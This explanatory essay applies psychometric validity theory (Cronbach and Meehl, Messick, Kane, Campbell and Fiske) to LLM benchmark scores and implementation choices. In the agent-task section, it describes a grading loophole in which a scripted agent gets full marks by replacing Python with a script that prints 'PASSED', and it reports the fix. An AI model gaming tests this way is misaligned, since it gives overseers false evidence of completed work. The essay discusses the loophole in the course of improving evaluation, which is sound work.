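# Construct validity and generalizability theory for LLM benchmarks, and why implementation choices are part of the measurement

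## What stands between a model and its benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. For large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and buyers consult them when choosing one.

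Most people who read a benchmark score want to know about the construct, the attribute that the test's makers intend it to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or skill at repairing software. Evaluators assess the construct through the benchmark's items, which are individual questions or tasks. The implementation is everything the evaluator decides in getting from the items to the published score: the prompt and any examples in it, the answer format, the sampling settings, the method of extracting and grading answers, the software around the model, and the way of averaging.

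Competent evaluators make these choices differently. In October 2024 the developer Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, ran the model on the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not tell which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has tools for working out what two evaluators have measured when they run the same dataset and get different scores. These tools are easiest to understand after following an item all the way to its score.

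### A multiple-choice question

A harness is the program that sends test items to a model, collects the answers and scores them. Evaluators usually rebuild a test inside a harness that handles many benchmarks instead of running the code that came with the dataset, so several versions of the same test are in use. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three versions of a single exam.

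The harness first wraps the question in a prompt template. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the templates that four harnesses use for GPQA Diamond. One ends with "Let's think step by step". Another also prompts the model to reason, and requires the last line to be "Answer:" followed by a letter. A third requires the same last line but doesn't prompt the model to reason, and the fourth requests only the letter of the final answer.

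Some evaluators also put worked examples before the question. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gave every model the same five solved questions per subject. Examples matter most for a base model, which is trained only to continue text and may not produce the kind of continuation the evaluator wants when given the question alone.

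The harnesses also differ in their sampling settings. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. The temperature controls how the harness picks from these. At 0, it always picks the most probable token; at 1, it picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The default temperatures in the four harnesses are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Such choices may not matter much. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance with 198 questions.

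The way of reading off the answer is a less obvious choice. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb in photosynthesis. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options with labels, and the harness checks whether A, B, C or D has the highest probability as the next token. In the cloze format the options do not appear in the prompt at all. The harness attaches each answer text to the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the arithmetic. For a question *x* and an answer *a* made up of tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on,

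log P(*a* | *x*) = log P(*a*₁ | *x*) + log P(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + …

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so long answers tend to score lower when these values are summed. Suppose "oxygen" is one token with a log-probability of −2, while "carbon dioxide" is two tokens at −1.2 each, or −2.4 in total. The raw sums select oxygen, which is wrong. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens selects carbon dioxide, −1.2 against −2, although the model and its probabilities are the same. Other harnesses divide by the number of characters or bytes, or subtract the log-probability that the answer would have without the question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are common anyway.

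The third method is to let the model write freely and search the text for its answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), probability scoring is more common for models still in pretraining, and matching generated text is standard for models that have been trained further. Outside evaluators often have to use generated text because many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities.

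Free-text answers need their own scoring rules. Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts an answer without the expected pattern as incorrect, and UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* scores empty answers and refusals as zero and keeps them in the denominator. A model that writes "the second option is right" when the expected pattern is "ANSWER: B" therefore scores zero, even if B is correct. Biderman and colleagues point out that without the extraction code and the model's outputs, nobody can tell formatting failures from wrong answers.

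Evaluators grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing its letter with the answer key. For open-ended answers, many use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, so the choice of judge is also part of the implementation. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* includes a judge that uses grading guidance supplied with each item.

The last step is averaging the results. MMLU's subjects differ in size, and the official script averages over all questions, while some evaluators average the subject scores. If one subject has 300 questions and another has 100, a model that gets 60% of the first and 80% of the second right scores 65% by the official method and 70% by the other. Biderman and colleagues report that this choice changes actual MMLU scores by several percentage points.

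Even the company that hosts a model can affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting services, kept everything else constant, and found score differences for every model. Some services cut answers short or returned errors, which counted as failures.

### A task for an agent

Benchmark items look different for agents, which are models that act over many steps. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of real software repairs. Each item contains a written instruction, a container (a sealed copy of a computer system) with the code from before the repair, and hidden tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and must pass after the repair, while others already pass and must still pass afterward.

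A language model alone can only produce text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. (Some writers call this an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the harness that runs the evaluation.) UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents a common design. The model writes a message containing a command, the scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads the updated conversation and writes again. This repeats until the model calls a "submit" tool.

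Most of the evaluator's decisions sit in the details of that loop:

- **Tools.** The scaffold mini-swe-agent, as Dan and colleagues used it, offers a single command line and kills any command after 30 seconds. OpenCode adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing, with no such limit. A test suite that takes a minute finishes normally under OpenCode, but under mini-swe-agent only if the model runs it in the background.
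- **Memory.** A long conversation can outgrow the amount of text a model can take in. The UK AISI scaffold then stops by default, though an evaluator can have it summarise or drop older messages and carry on.
- **Retries.** The same scaffold allows one submission unless the evaluator permits more, in which case the model learns that its answer was wrong and tries again. In the cybersecurity test in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the agent could submit as often as it liked.
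- **Stopping.** That cybersecurity test ended at 2.5 million tokens if nothing else ended it first. Dan and colleagues allow 50 minutes and grade whatever repair exists at the deadline. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a run of an older set of software repairs, forces a submission after 2 million tokens, not counting text that the model has already processed and stored.

Grading an agent by running tests can introduce errors that a multiple-choice key does not. The original harness for SWE-Bench Pro ran the hidden tests in the container the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without repairing anything by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". They now copy the agent's changes into a fresh container and run the tests there.

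Errors can also make a score too low. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Among other problems, the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the 53-point gain came from the grader and how much from the scaffold.

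The scaffold can be a nuisance or part of what an evaluator wants to know, depending on the purpose. SWE-bench keeps one leaderboard for whole systems of any design and another that runs every model in the same minimal scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction, between evaluating a model and evaluating the model and scaffold that someone will deploy together.

### Variance, correlation and interaction

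Three statistical ideas describe how changing the implementation affects a set of scores. The table gives invented scores for three models. The last two columns show two possible sets of scores from a second implementation, each to be compared with the same Implementation 1 scores.

| Model | Implementation 1 | Implementation 2, order kept | Implementation 2, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 80 |
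| B | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 60 |

Variance measures how spread out scores are. Under implementation 1, the mean is 60, and the three models' scores differ from it by −10, 0 and +10 points. The squares of these differences add up to 200, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of models, gives a variance of 100. If all three models had scored 60, the variance would be zero and the scores would give no basis for choosing between them. Much of measurement theory is about where variance comes from, and in particular how much of it reflects real differences between models.

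Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. When implementation 2 raises every score by ten points and keeps the models in the same order, its correlation with implementation 1 is exactly +1, because a shift that all models share doesn't affect correlation. When implementation 2 reverses the order, the correlation is −1.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the order-kept case, switching implementations adds ten points to every model's score, so model and implementation do not interact. In the reversed case, the switch adds thirty points to A's score and ten to B's, and subtracts ten from C's. The average effect is still ten points, so the average alone would not reveal the interaction. Each model in the reversed case has a mean score of 65 across the two implementations, so the combined results give no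 evidence that any model is better overall, even though either implementation alone would produce a clear ranking.

Real scores show both mild and severe interactions. Biderman and colleagues tested five older models on the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions. Mistral-7B led Falcon-7B by 10 points in the cloze format and by 46 in the letter format. The order of the five models hardly changed, and the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.98. So scores can correlate highly despite a large interaction, as long as it widens the gaps between models without reversing them.

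Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training text, and found that two evaluation setups ranked them in close to opposite orders. One setup used the cloze format and counted correct answers; the other used the letter format and recorded the probability of the right answer. The setups also differed in how they adjusted for answer length and combined the tasks. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was −0.6, which for six models without ties means that the setups disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs. The training text that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other, so a developer choosing text for a larger model would have made opposite decisions depending on the setup.

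Small tests can also show an apparent interaction by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models on 15 customer-service tasks, from one task to three. Running each task only once produced noise of about the same size.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a result would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the interpretation of the score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Reliability is therefore not enough for validity, but it is necessary, because a thermometer whose readings vary at random can't support any interpretation.

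A benchmark score can be repeatable and still misrepresent what a model knows. On the easier half of ARC, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, scored 72.4% in the cloze format but only 26.5%, with a margin of 1.8 points, in the letter format. Nearly all the questions have four options, so the letter-format score is about what a model that knew no elementary science would get by guessing. Rerunning the test with the same settings should give practically the same figure, because this kind of scoring involves no random sampling. When the researchers read what the model wrote in response to letter-style prompts, they found that it was failing to follow the format.

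The figure of 26.5% is therefore reliable but invalid as a measure of scientific knowledge. It would be good evidence that GPT-NeoX-20B cannot use lettered options, so a score is valid only in relation to a particular claim. The margin of 1.8 points does not reflect the problem, because it estimates only how much the result would change with a different draw of similar questions in the same format. Biderman and colleagues add that if the letter format had been standard when the model was released, its developers might well have concluded that their training data was worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

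## What construct validity requires of a benchmark

The researchers who tested GPT-NeoX could tell that its letter-format score was misleading because they could compare it with a score from another format. Evaluators who want to measure reasoning have no such reference, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning ability directly. Psychologists had the same problem with attributes such as anxiety and intelligence. In the 1950s they introduced the term construct validity for how well evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of such an attribute. They have disagreed ever since about what the evidence must show, and the main accounts give the testing procedure different roles.

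### A network of expected relations

Before *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), psychologists could validate a test by comparing its scores with a criterion, such as later success in a job, or by defining a body of content and drawing the items from it systematically. Cronbach and Meehl dealt with attributes that no criterion or body of content fully captures. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that connect constructs with each other and with things people can observe. Researchers use the network to predict how test scores will relate to other measurements, and then check the predictions.

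Their main example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to use the test to predict sweating, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat too. Further studies then find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern supports the anxiety interpretation because a theory of anxiety can explain it and a theory of ambition can't.

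Cronbach and Meehl doubted that construct validity could usually be summed up in one number, but they showed how to set limits on the share of a test's variance that reflects the construct. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, here 16%. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36%. Creativity therefore accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variance. An evaluator could do the same calculation for a reasoning benchmark and a separate test of following format instructions.

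In this account, the testing procedure can limit validity. Cronbach and Meehl mention personality tests whose results depend on the examiner, and questionnaires whose results change when respondents are told to impress an employer instead of telling the truth. They also cite a data-interpretation test whose scores depended heavily on a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the question. They held that any rescoring of an existing test needs validation with fresh data. By that standard, an evaluator who replaces a benchmark's answer-extraction script cannot rely only on the evidence for the old scores.

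The method's inventors acknowledged that a failed prediction is ambiguous, because the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor check of either. A well-confirmed theory narrows the possible explanations, but there are few established relations to use for a new construct.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected the focus on relations between constructs. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age. Even a strong correlation would not make shoe size a valid test of reading, because differences in reading skill do not cause differences in shoe size.

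Part of the dispute is about which question a theory of validity should address. In a separate essay, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh distinguish what it means for a test to be valid from how anyone can know that it is, how to investigate it, and when to use the scores. They complain that theorists have neglected the first question. On the causal definition, a test can be valid before anyone has collected evidence for it, just as a thermometer can be accurate before anyone has checked it.

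In the causal account, the attribute affects the score through the measurement procedure. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes that produce this effect. For a benchmark, these include the prompt, the model's production of an answer, and the extraction and grading of that answer. The letter format prevented any scientific knowledge GPT-NeoX had from affecting its score.

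### How a score's meaning can go wrong

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated validity as a property of what scores mean and how people act on them, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the items, who is answering them, and under what conditions, so the same test can support an interpretation for one group but not for another.

Messick named two threats to score meaning. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as when a reasoning benchmark contains only arithmetic word problems. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can make a test too hard for some test-takers, as when a history exam uses difficult English, or too easy for others, as when they already know a reading passage. A strict output format could make a benchmark too hard for an LLM,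 and test questions in its training data could make it too easy.

Messick includes "method variance", such as guessing habits, in construct-irrelevant variance. He defines this excess variance as reliable, so repeating the test does not average it away.

Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on what the score is used to claim. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it belongs to the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, the ability to produce valid JSON is irrelevant to whether a model understands chemistry but matters if the claim is that the model can feed results into laboratory software. An evaluator therefore can't classify an effect of the prompt or format as error before stating what the score is supposed to mean.

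Messick also divided the evidence for validity into six aspects. The examples in the table apply them to an LLM benchmark for reasoning.

| Aspect | What the evidence should show | Example for a reasoning benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items are relevant and cover the construct | Items include deduction and planning as well as arithmetic |
| Substantive | Test-takers use the processes that the construct implies | Models work out answers instead of recalling them |
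| Structural | The scoring rule fits the structure of the construct | A total score does not hide a missing sub-skill |
| Generalizability | The interpretation holds across tasks, settings, occasions and raters | A different grader gives similar results |
| External | Relations with other measures match the theory | Scores agree more with other reasoning tests than with tests of other abilities |
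| Consequential | Harm from using the scores does not come from flaws in the test | A model does not lose a contract because of its punctuation |

Implementation choices appear in several rows of the table. Averaging concerns structure, changing the grader concerns generalizability, and a prompt that gives away the answer would undermine the substantive evidence.

The last row is the most controversial. Messick held that a bad consequence counts against a test's validity only when it results from a fault in the measurement, such as underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. If a low score is accurate and someone suffers for it, the problem is one of policy. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, nevertheless argues that theorists have made "validity" cover two incompatible things, the support for what a score means and the support for using it. The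 professional standards of the American educational and psychological associations join the two, defining validity by how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, counts this combination as progress after a century of disagreement.

Even if one word covers both questions, keeping them apart is useful in practice for benchmarks. The people who build a benchmark can collect evidence about what its scores mean, but they rarely know who will rely on the scores or for what, so the organisation that deploys a model has to supply the rest of the evidence.

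### From a score to a decision

Knowing the kinds of validity evidence doesn't tell an evaluator which to collect first. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the validity literature explained how to gather each kind but gave little help in choosing among them, which encouraged researchers to gather whatever was convenient. Kane compared them to a pilot who has lost the radio and compass but reports that the plane is making excellent time because of a tail wind.

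Kane's remedy was to write out the reasoning from the score to the conclusion, with its assumptions, as an "interpretive argument". A second argument, the "validity argument", then evaluates whether the first is plausible. The evidence to look for is whatever bears on the most doubtful assumptions. Kumazawa (熊澤), a researcher in language testing, lists the four inferences in Kane's later work:

1. Scoring goes from what the test-taker did to an observed score.
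2. Generalization goes from the observed score to the universe score, which is the average score the test-taker would get over all the conditions the claim covers.
3. Extrapolation goes from the universe score to a target score, meaning performance outside the test.
4. Decision goes from the target score to a use.

Suppose a law firm reads that a model scored 72% on a reasoning benchmark and concludes that the model reasons well enough for legal work. The benchmark has 500 multiple-choice questions, of which the model got 360 right. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

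The firm assumes that the harness marked every answer correctly. If the prompt did not explain the required last line, or the extraction pattern is too strict, some of the 140 failures may be correct answers in the wrong form. Someone can check by reading them. If 25 turn out to be correct, the score should be 77%.

**Generalization.** If the 500 questions are a random sample of similar questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. That margin covers only the choice of questions. If another sensible prompt would have produced 64%, then 72% is a poor estimate of how the model does across sensible prompts, however many questions the benchmark has. The evaluator could avoid this problem by restricting the claim to one exact prompt, but the firm's conclusion isn't restricted that way. Almost all interpretations of test scores generalize beyond the observations actually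 made, according to Kane (2013), quoted in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026).

**Extrapolation.** The firm needs to know how the model would perform on its own cases. Legal work involves long files, conflicting authorities and facts a client forgot to mention, and a test of short multiple-choice questions underrepresents all of them. The scoring code checks only the final letter, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning gets full marks, while a lawyer has to be able to defend the reasoning. The firm would probably also use a different prompt, with documents and search tools the benchmark did not provide. To test this step, experienced lawyers could mark memos by several models without knowing which model wrote which, and the firm could check whether models with higher benchmark scores get higher marks.

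**Decision.** "Well enough" requires a cut-off, which should depend on how much harm mistakes would do. A firm whose lawyers check every citation can accept a weaker model than one that sends memos straight to clients. Averaging can also hide a weakness. The model might get the same 360 correct answers by scoring 80% on 400 routine questions and 40% on 100 questions about conflicting precedents. Messick made a similar criticism of Kane's example of a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane had examined seven assumptions but not the use of a total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others.

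Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Kane compared the steps to the spans of a bridge, which can't be crossed if even one span fails. The law firm's weakest step is extrapolation. Another 5,000 multiple-choice questions would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't make the test any more like legal work.

The firm could also make its task easier by claiming less. "Reasoning" is a theoretical construct, so supporting a claim about it requires a theory of what reasoning is and how it shows in behaviour. If the firm only wants to predict the quality of its own memos, it can drop the word and validate that prediction directly.

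### Validity theory reaches AI evaluation

Machine-learning researchers have long had their own method for the generalization step. They keep some data away from the model during training and test the model on it afterwards. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the resulting score as an average error over *n* items,

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *f* is the model, *x*ᵢ an item, *y*ᵢ its correct answer, and ℓ a rule that assigns an error, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. This average is a good estimate of the model's expected error on new items of the same sort if three conditions hold: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

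The notation suits a classifier that takes an image and returns a label. With an LLM, the harness puts the item into a prompt, the model replies, and *f*(*x*) is what the extraction code returns. So *f* includes much of the implementation as well as the model, and ℓ includes the grader. The three conditions support a conclusion about that combination, but a conclusion about the model alone needs further assumptions.

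Several researchers have argued that benchmark users overlook such assumptions. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) argues that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. On that view, a benchmark for general language ability has a problem from the start, because that ability is not a well-specified task. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework for evaluating general-purpose AI that starts from the claim an evaluator wants to make. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it as closely related to their own framework, which adapts Kane's method to benchmarks. In their framework, an evaluator defines the inference, lists the conditions it needs, looks for evidence for and against each one, and narrows the inference to fit the evidence.

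Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the method to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that computer-vision researchers long treated as a measure of progress. When other researchers rebuilt its test set following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but ranked in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but gives much weaker support to claims about how accurate models are on images in general.

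The scoring rule was also questionable, because it counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would earn full marks, while five reasonable guesses that included two other breeds of schnauzer but not the miniature would earn nothing.

The conclusion about rankings needs to be checked before it is applied to LLMs. It comes from rebuilding ImageNet with different images. In the comparison of six Norwegian models described earlier, the evaluation setup changed instead, and the ranking nearly reversed.

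Freiesleben and Zezulka's other case, a sociology benchmark, shows that conclusions drawn from low scores need an argument too. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using survey data from thousands of families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was about 0.23. Later interviews with 40 of the families uncovered influences that the survey had not recorded, such as one child's strong support from people outside the immediate family. The scores therefore support a conclusion about prediction from the data researchers usually have, rather than the broader conclusion that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

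For abilities such as reasoning, Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends going back to Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben argues that Kane's approach concentrates on what follows from a score and gives little help in working out what reasoning is. Freiesleben also argues that the causal account demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and because researchers who study the inner workings of LLMs have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition.

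The proposal takes its first network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In this theory, reasoning is a broad capability made up of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and is related to other capabilities such as working memory. Evaluators would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, and check whether this score relates to scores for other capabilities as the theory predicts. If a model did very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, either the benchmarks or the theory would need revision, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

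Borsboom and colleagues had already objected that hardly any psychological term has a network rich enough to identify it. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running more benchmarks on the same models is easy. That answers the worry about too little data, but not the causal objection, which Freiesleben quotes, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben accepts that a good fit between scores and network would not prove a cause. When many benchmarks run in the same harness, their scores may also correlate because the models differ in how well they handle its prompts and answer formats, and adding more benchmarks from that harness would only repeat the pattern.

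Using a theory of human abilities is also risky. Freiesleben defends it as a starting point because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense, whatever the benchmark's makers intend, but acknowledges that the right network for LLMs may be different.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how far the makers of LLM benchmarks had taken up these ideas. The researchers started with 46,114 articles from three leading machine learning conferences (2018 to 2024) and three leading language processing conferences (2020 to 2024). Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. They compared GPT-4o mini's judgments with human ones on 50 articles, then used the model to screen the search results, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then excluded articles that did not introduce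 a new or substantially changed benchmark of LLM capabilities, leaving 445.

One reviewer coded each article with a detailed questionnaire about the benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and the claims its authors made. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, which the first reviewer then checked. To test the coding, the team had 46 articles reviewed twice. Agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages deserve little weight.

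| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors define what they are measuring | 78.2% |
| They treat it as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| All items come from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Scoring uses exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Scoring uses an LLM judge, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Authors report uncertainty or use statistical tests | 16.0% |
| They compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
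| They offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Among the articles that gave a definition, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

It is easy to read too much into the 53.4% figure. The reviewers recorded whether each article included an assessment of its own benchmark's validity, and they accepted arguments as modest as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Nearly half of the articles included no such assessment. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, including some that developers rely on.

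The questionnaire covered some implementation choices, including response format, scoring metric, averaging and the use of worked examples. It had no question about prompt wording, sampling settings or extraction code, so the review can't show how many benchmark authors checked whether their scores depended on them.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist, that go further than the questionnaire. They advise evaluators to define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test questions leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify construct validity. To keep out unrelated abilities, they advise testing the effect of format constraints and validating any automatic extraction of answers. If a benchmark needs a strict format, evaluators can test formatting skill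 separately or allow retries to distinguish formatting failures from wrong answers.

In their final recommendation, Bean and colleagues say that authors should explain every decision between the definition of the phenomenon and the claim, including "the code implementation of the task". They illustrate this with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its creators wanted to measure reasoning, recognised that arithmetic errors would interfere, and gave their own model a calculator. Other evaluators may not provide one, so Bean and colleagues recommend building arithmetic support into the benchmark. For example, the model could answer with an expression such as 48 + 24, which the scoring code would evaluate. A model that sets up the problem correctly would then get the mark whether or not the evaluator supplied a calculator.

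## Separating trait from method with the multitrait-multimethod matrix

A correlation between two benchmarks run in the same harness may come from the harness as well as from the models' abilities. Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires and ratings. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring each of several constructs, which they called "traits", by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

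### The trait-method unit

Campbell and Fiske described every test as a "trait-method unit". Some of its features represent the construct, and others belong to the method and could also appear in a test of something else. In a multiple-choice medical benchmark, the clinical facts represent the construct, while the lettered options and the extraction code belong to the method. Both contribute to differences in scores, and the part that comes from the method is called a method effect.

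A researcher who measures each construct in only one way can mistake a method effect for evidence about the constructs. Suppose a theory predicts that A and B are related and that C is separate from both. If the researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behavior, the results may fit the theory only because A and B share a method. An evaluator could make the same mistake by grading essays and legal advice with one LLM judge and arithmetic by exact matching, then concluding that writing and legal skill are related.

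Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as regions on one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, with methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Comparing two halves of a test is slightly closer to validity than giving the same test twice, because the halves contain different items. For a benchmark, rerunning the same prompt checks reliability. Rewording the prompt is slightly closer to a check of validity, and replacing multiple choice with written answers is much closer.

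Agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct is convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske also required discriminant evidence, meaning that measures of different constructs agree less. Their classic example of a test that failed this requirement was a test of "social intelligence". Its parts correlated with parts of a general mental test at least as highly as with each other, so psychologists had no grounds for treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

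### Reading the matrix

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 models on mathematical reasoning and medical knowledge. Each model answers both sets of questions as multiple choice, scored by a script that extracts the letter, and as free response, scored by an LLM judge. Every model then has four scores. The table gives invented correlations between these scores. The values in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two runs of the same test.

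| | Mathematics, multiple choice | Medicine, multiple choice | Mathematics, free response | Medicine, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, multiple choice | (0.93) | | | |
| Medicine, multiple choice | 0.75 | (0.92) | | |
| Mathematics, free response | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.92) | |
| Medicine, free response | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | (0.93) |

The matrix contains four kinds of entry, depending on what the two scores have in common.

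| The two scores share | Campbell and Fiske's term | Values here |
|---|---|---|
| Construct and method | Monotrait-monomethod, or reliability diagonal | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Construct only | Monotrait-heteromethod, or validity diagonal | 0.60 and 0.55 |
| Method only | Heterotrait-monomethod | 0.75 and 0.70 |
| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod | 0.40 and 0.35 |

Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for reading such a matrix. The first concerns convergent evidence and the rest concern discriminant evidence.

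1. Measures of the same construct by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. At 0.60 and 0.55, both constructs pass.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between scores that share neither construct nor method. Both constructs pass again, since 0.60 and 0.55 exceed 0.40 and 0.35.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. Both constructs fail, because 0.75 and 0.70 exceed 0.60 and 0.55.
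4. The constructs should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the evaluator uses. Two constructs form only one pair, so there is no pattern to check. With a third construct, such as legal knowledge, the evaluator could see whether medicine is always closer to law than to mathematics.

The failure means that a model's multiple-choice mathematics score predicts its multiple-choice medical score better than it predicts its free-response mathematics score.

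The correlations between mathematics and medicine point to a method effect. They average 0.725 when the two tests share a method and 0.375 when they don't. If the tests correlated only because models good at mathematics tend to know medicine, the correlation would be about the same in both cases, because the constructs are the same. Sharing a method raises it. A strict extraction script might lower the same models' scores in both subjects, or the judge might favour models that write long, confident answers.

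The remaining correlation of 0.375 is harder to interpret because it could reflect a general ability that helps with both subjects, or something the two methods share, such as a system prompt that suits some models better than others. Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could usually hope only for evidence of "relative validity", meaning that measures of a trait share something beyond the variance due to method. The example provides that evidence, since it meets the second criterion.

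Differences in reliability can distort this reading. If one test is much less reliable than the others, its correlations will be low whatever it measures, and the other method's effect will look too large. A narrow range of ability can also distort the reading by lowering correlations. If all 200 models scored between 95% and 99% in mathematics, the evaluator could find poor convergence simply because the models differed so little.

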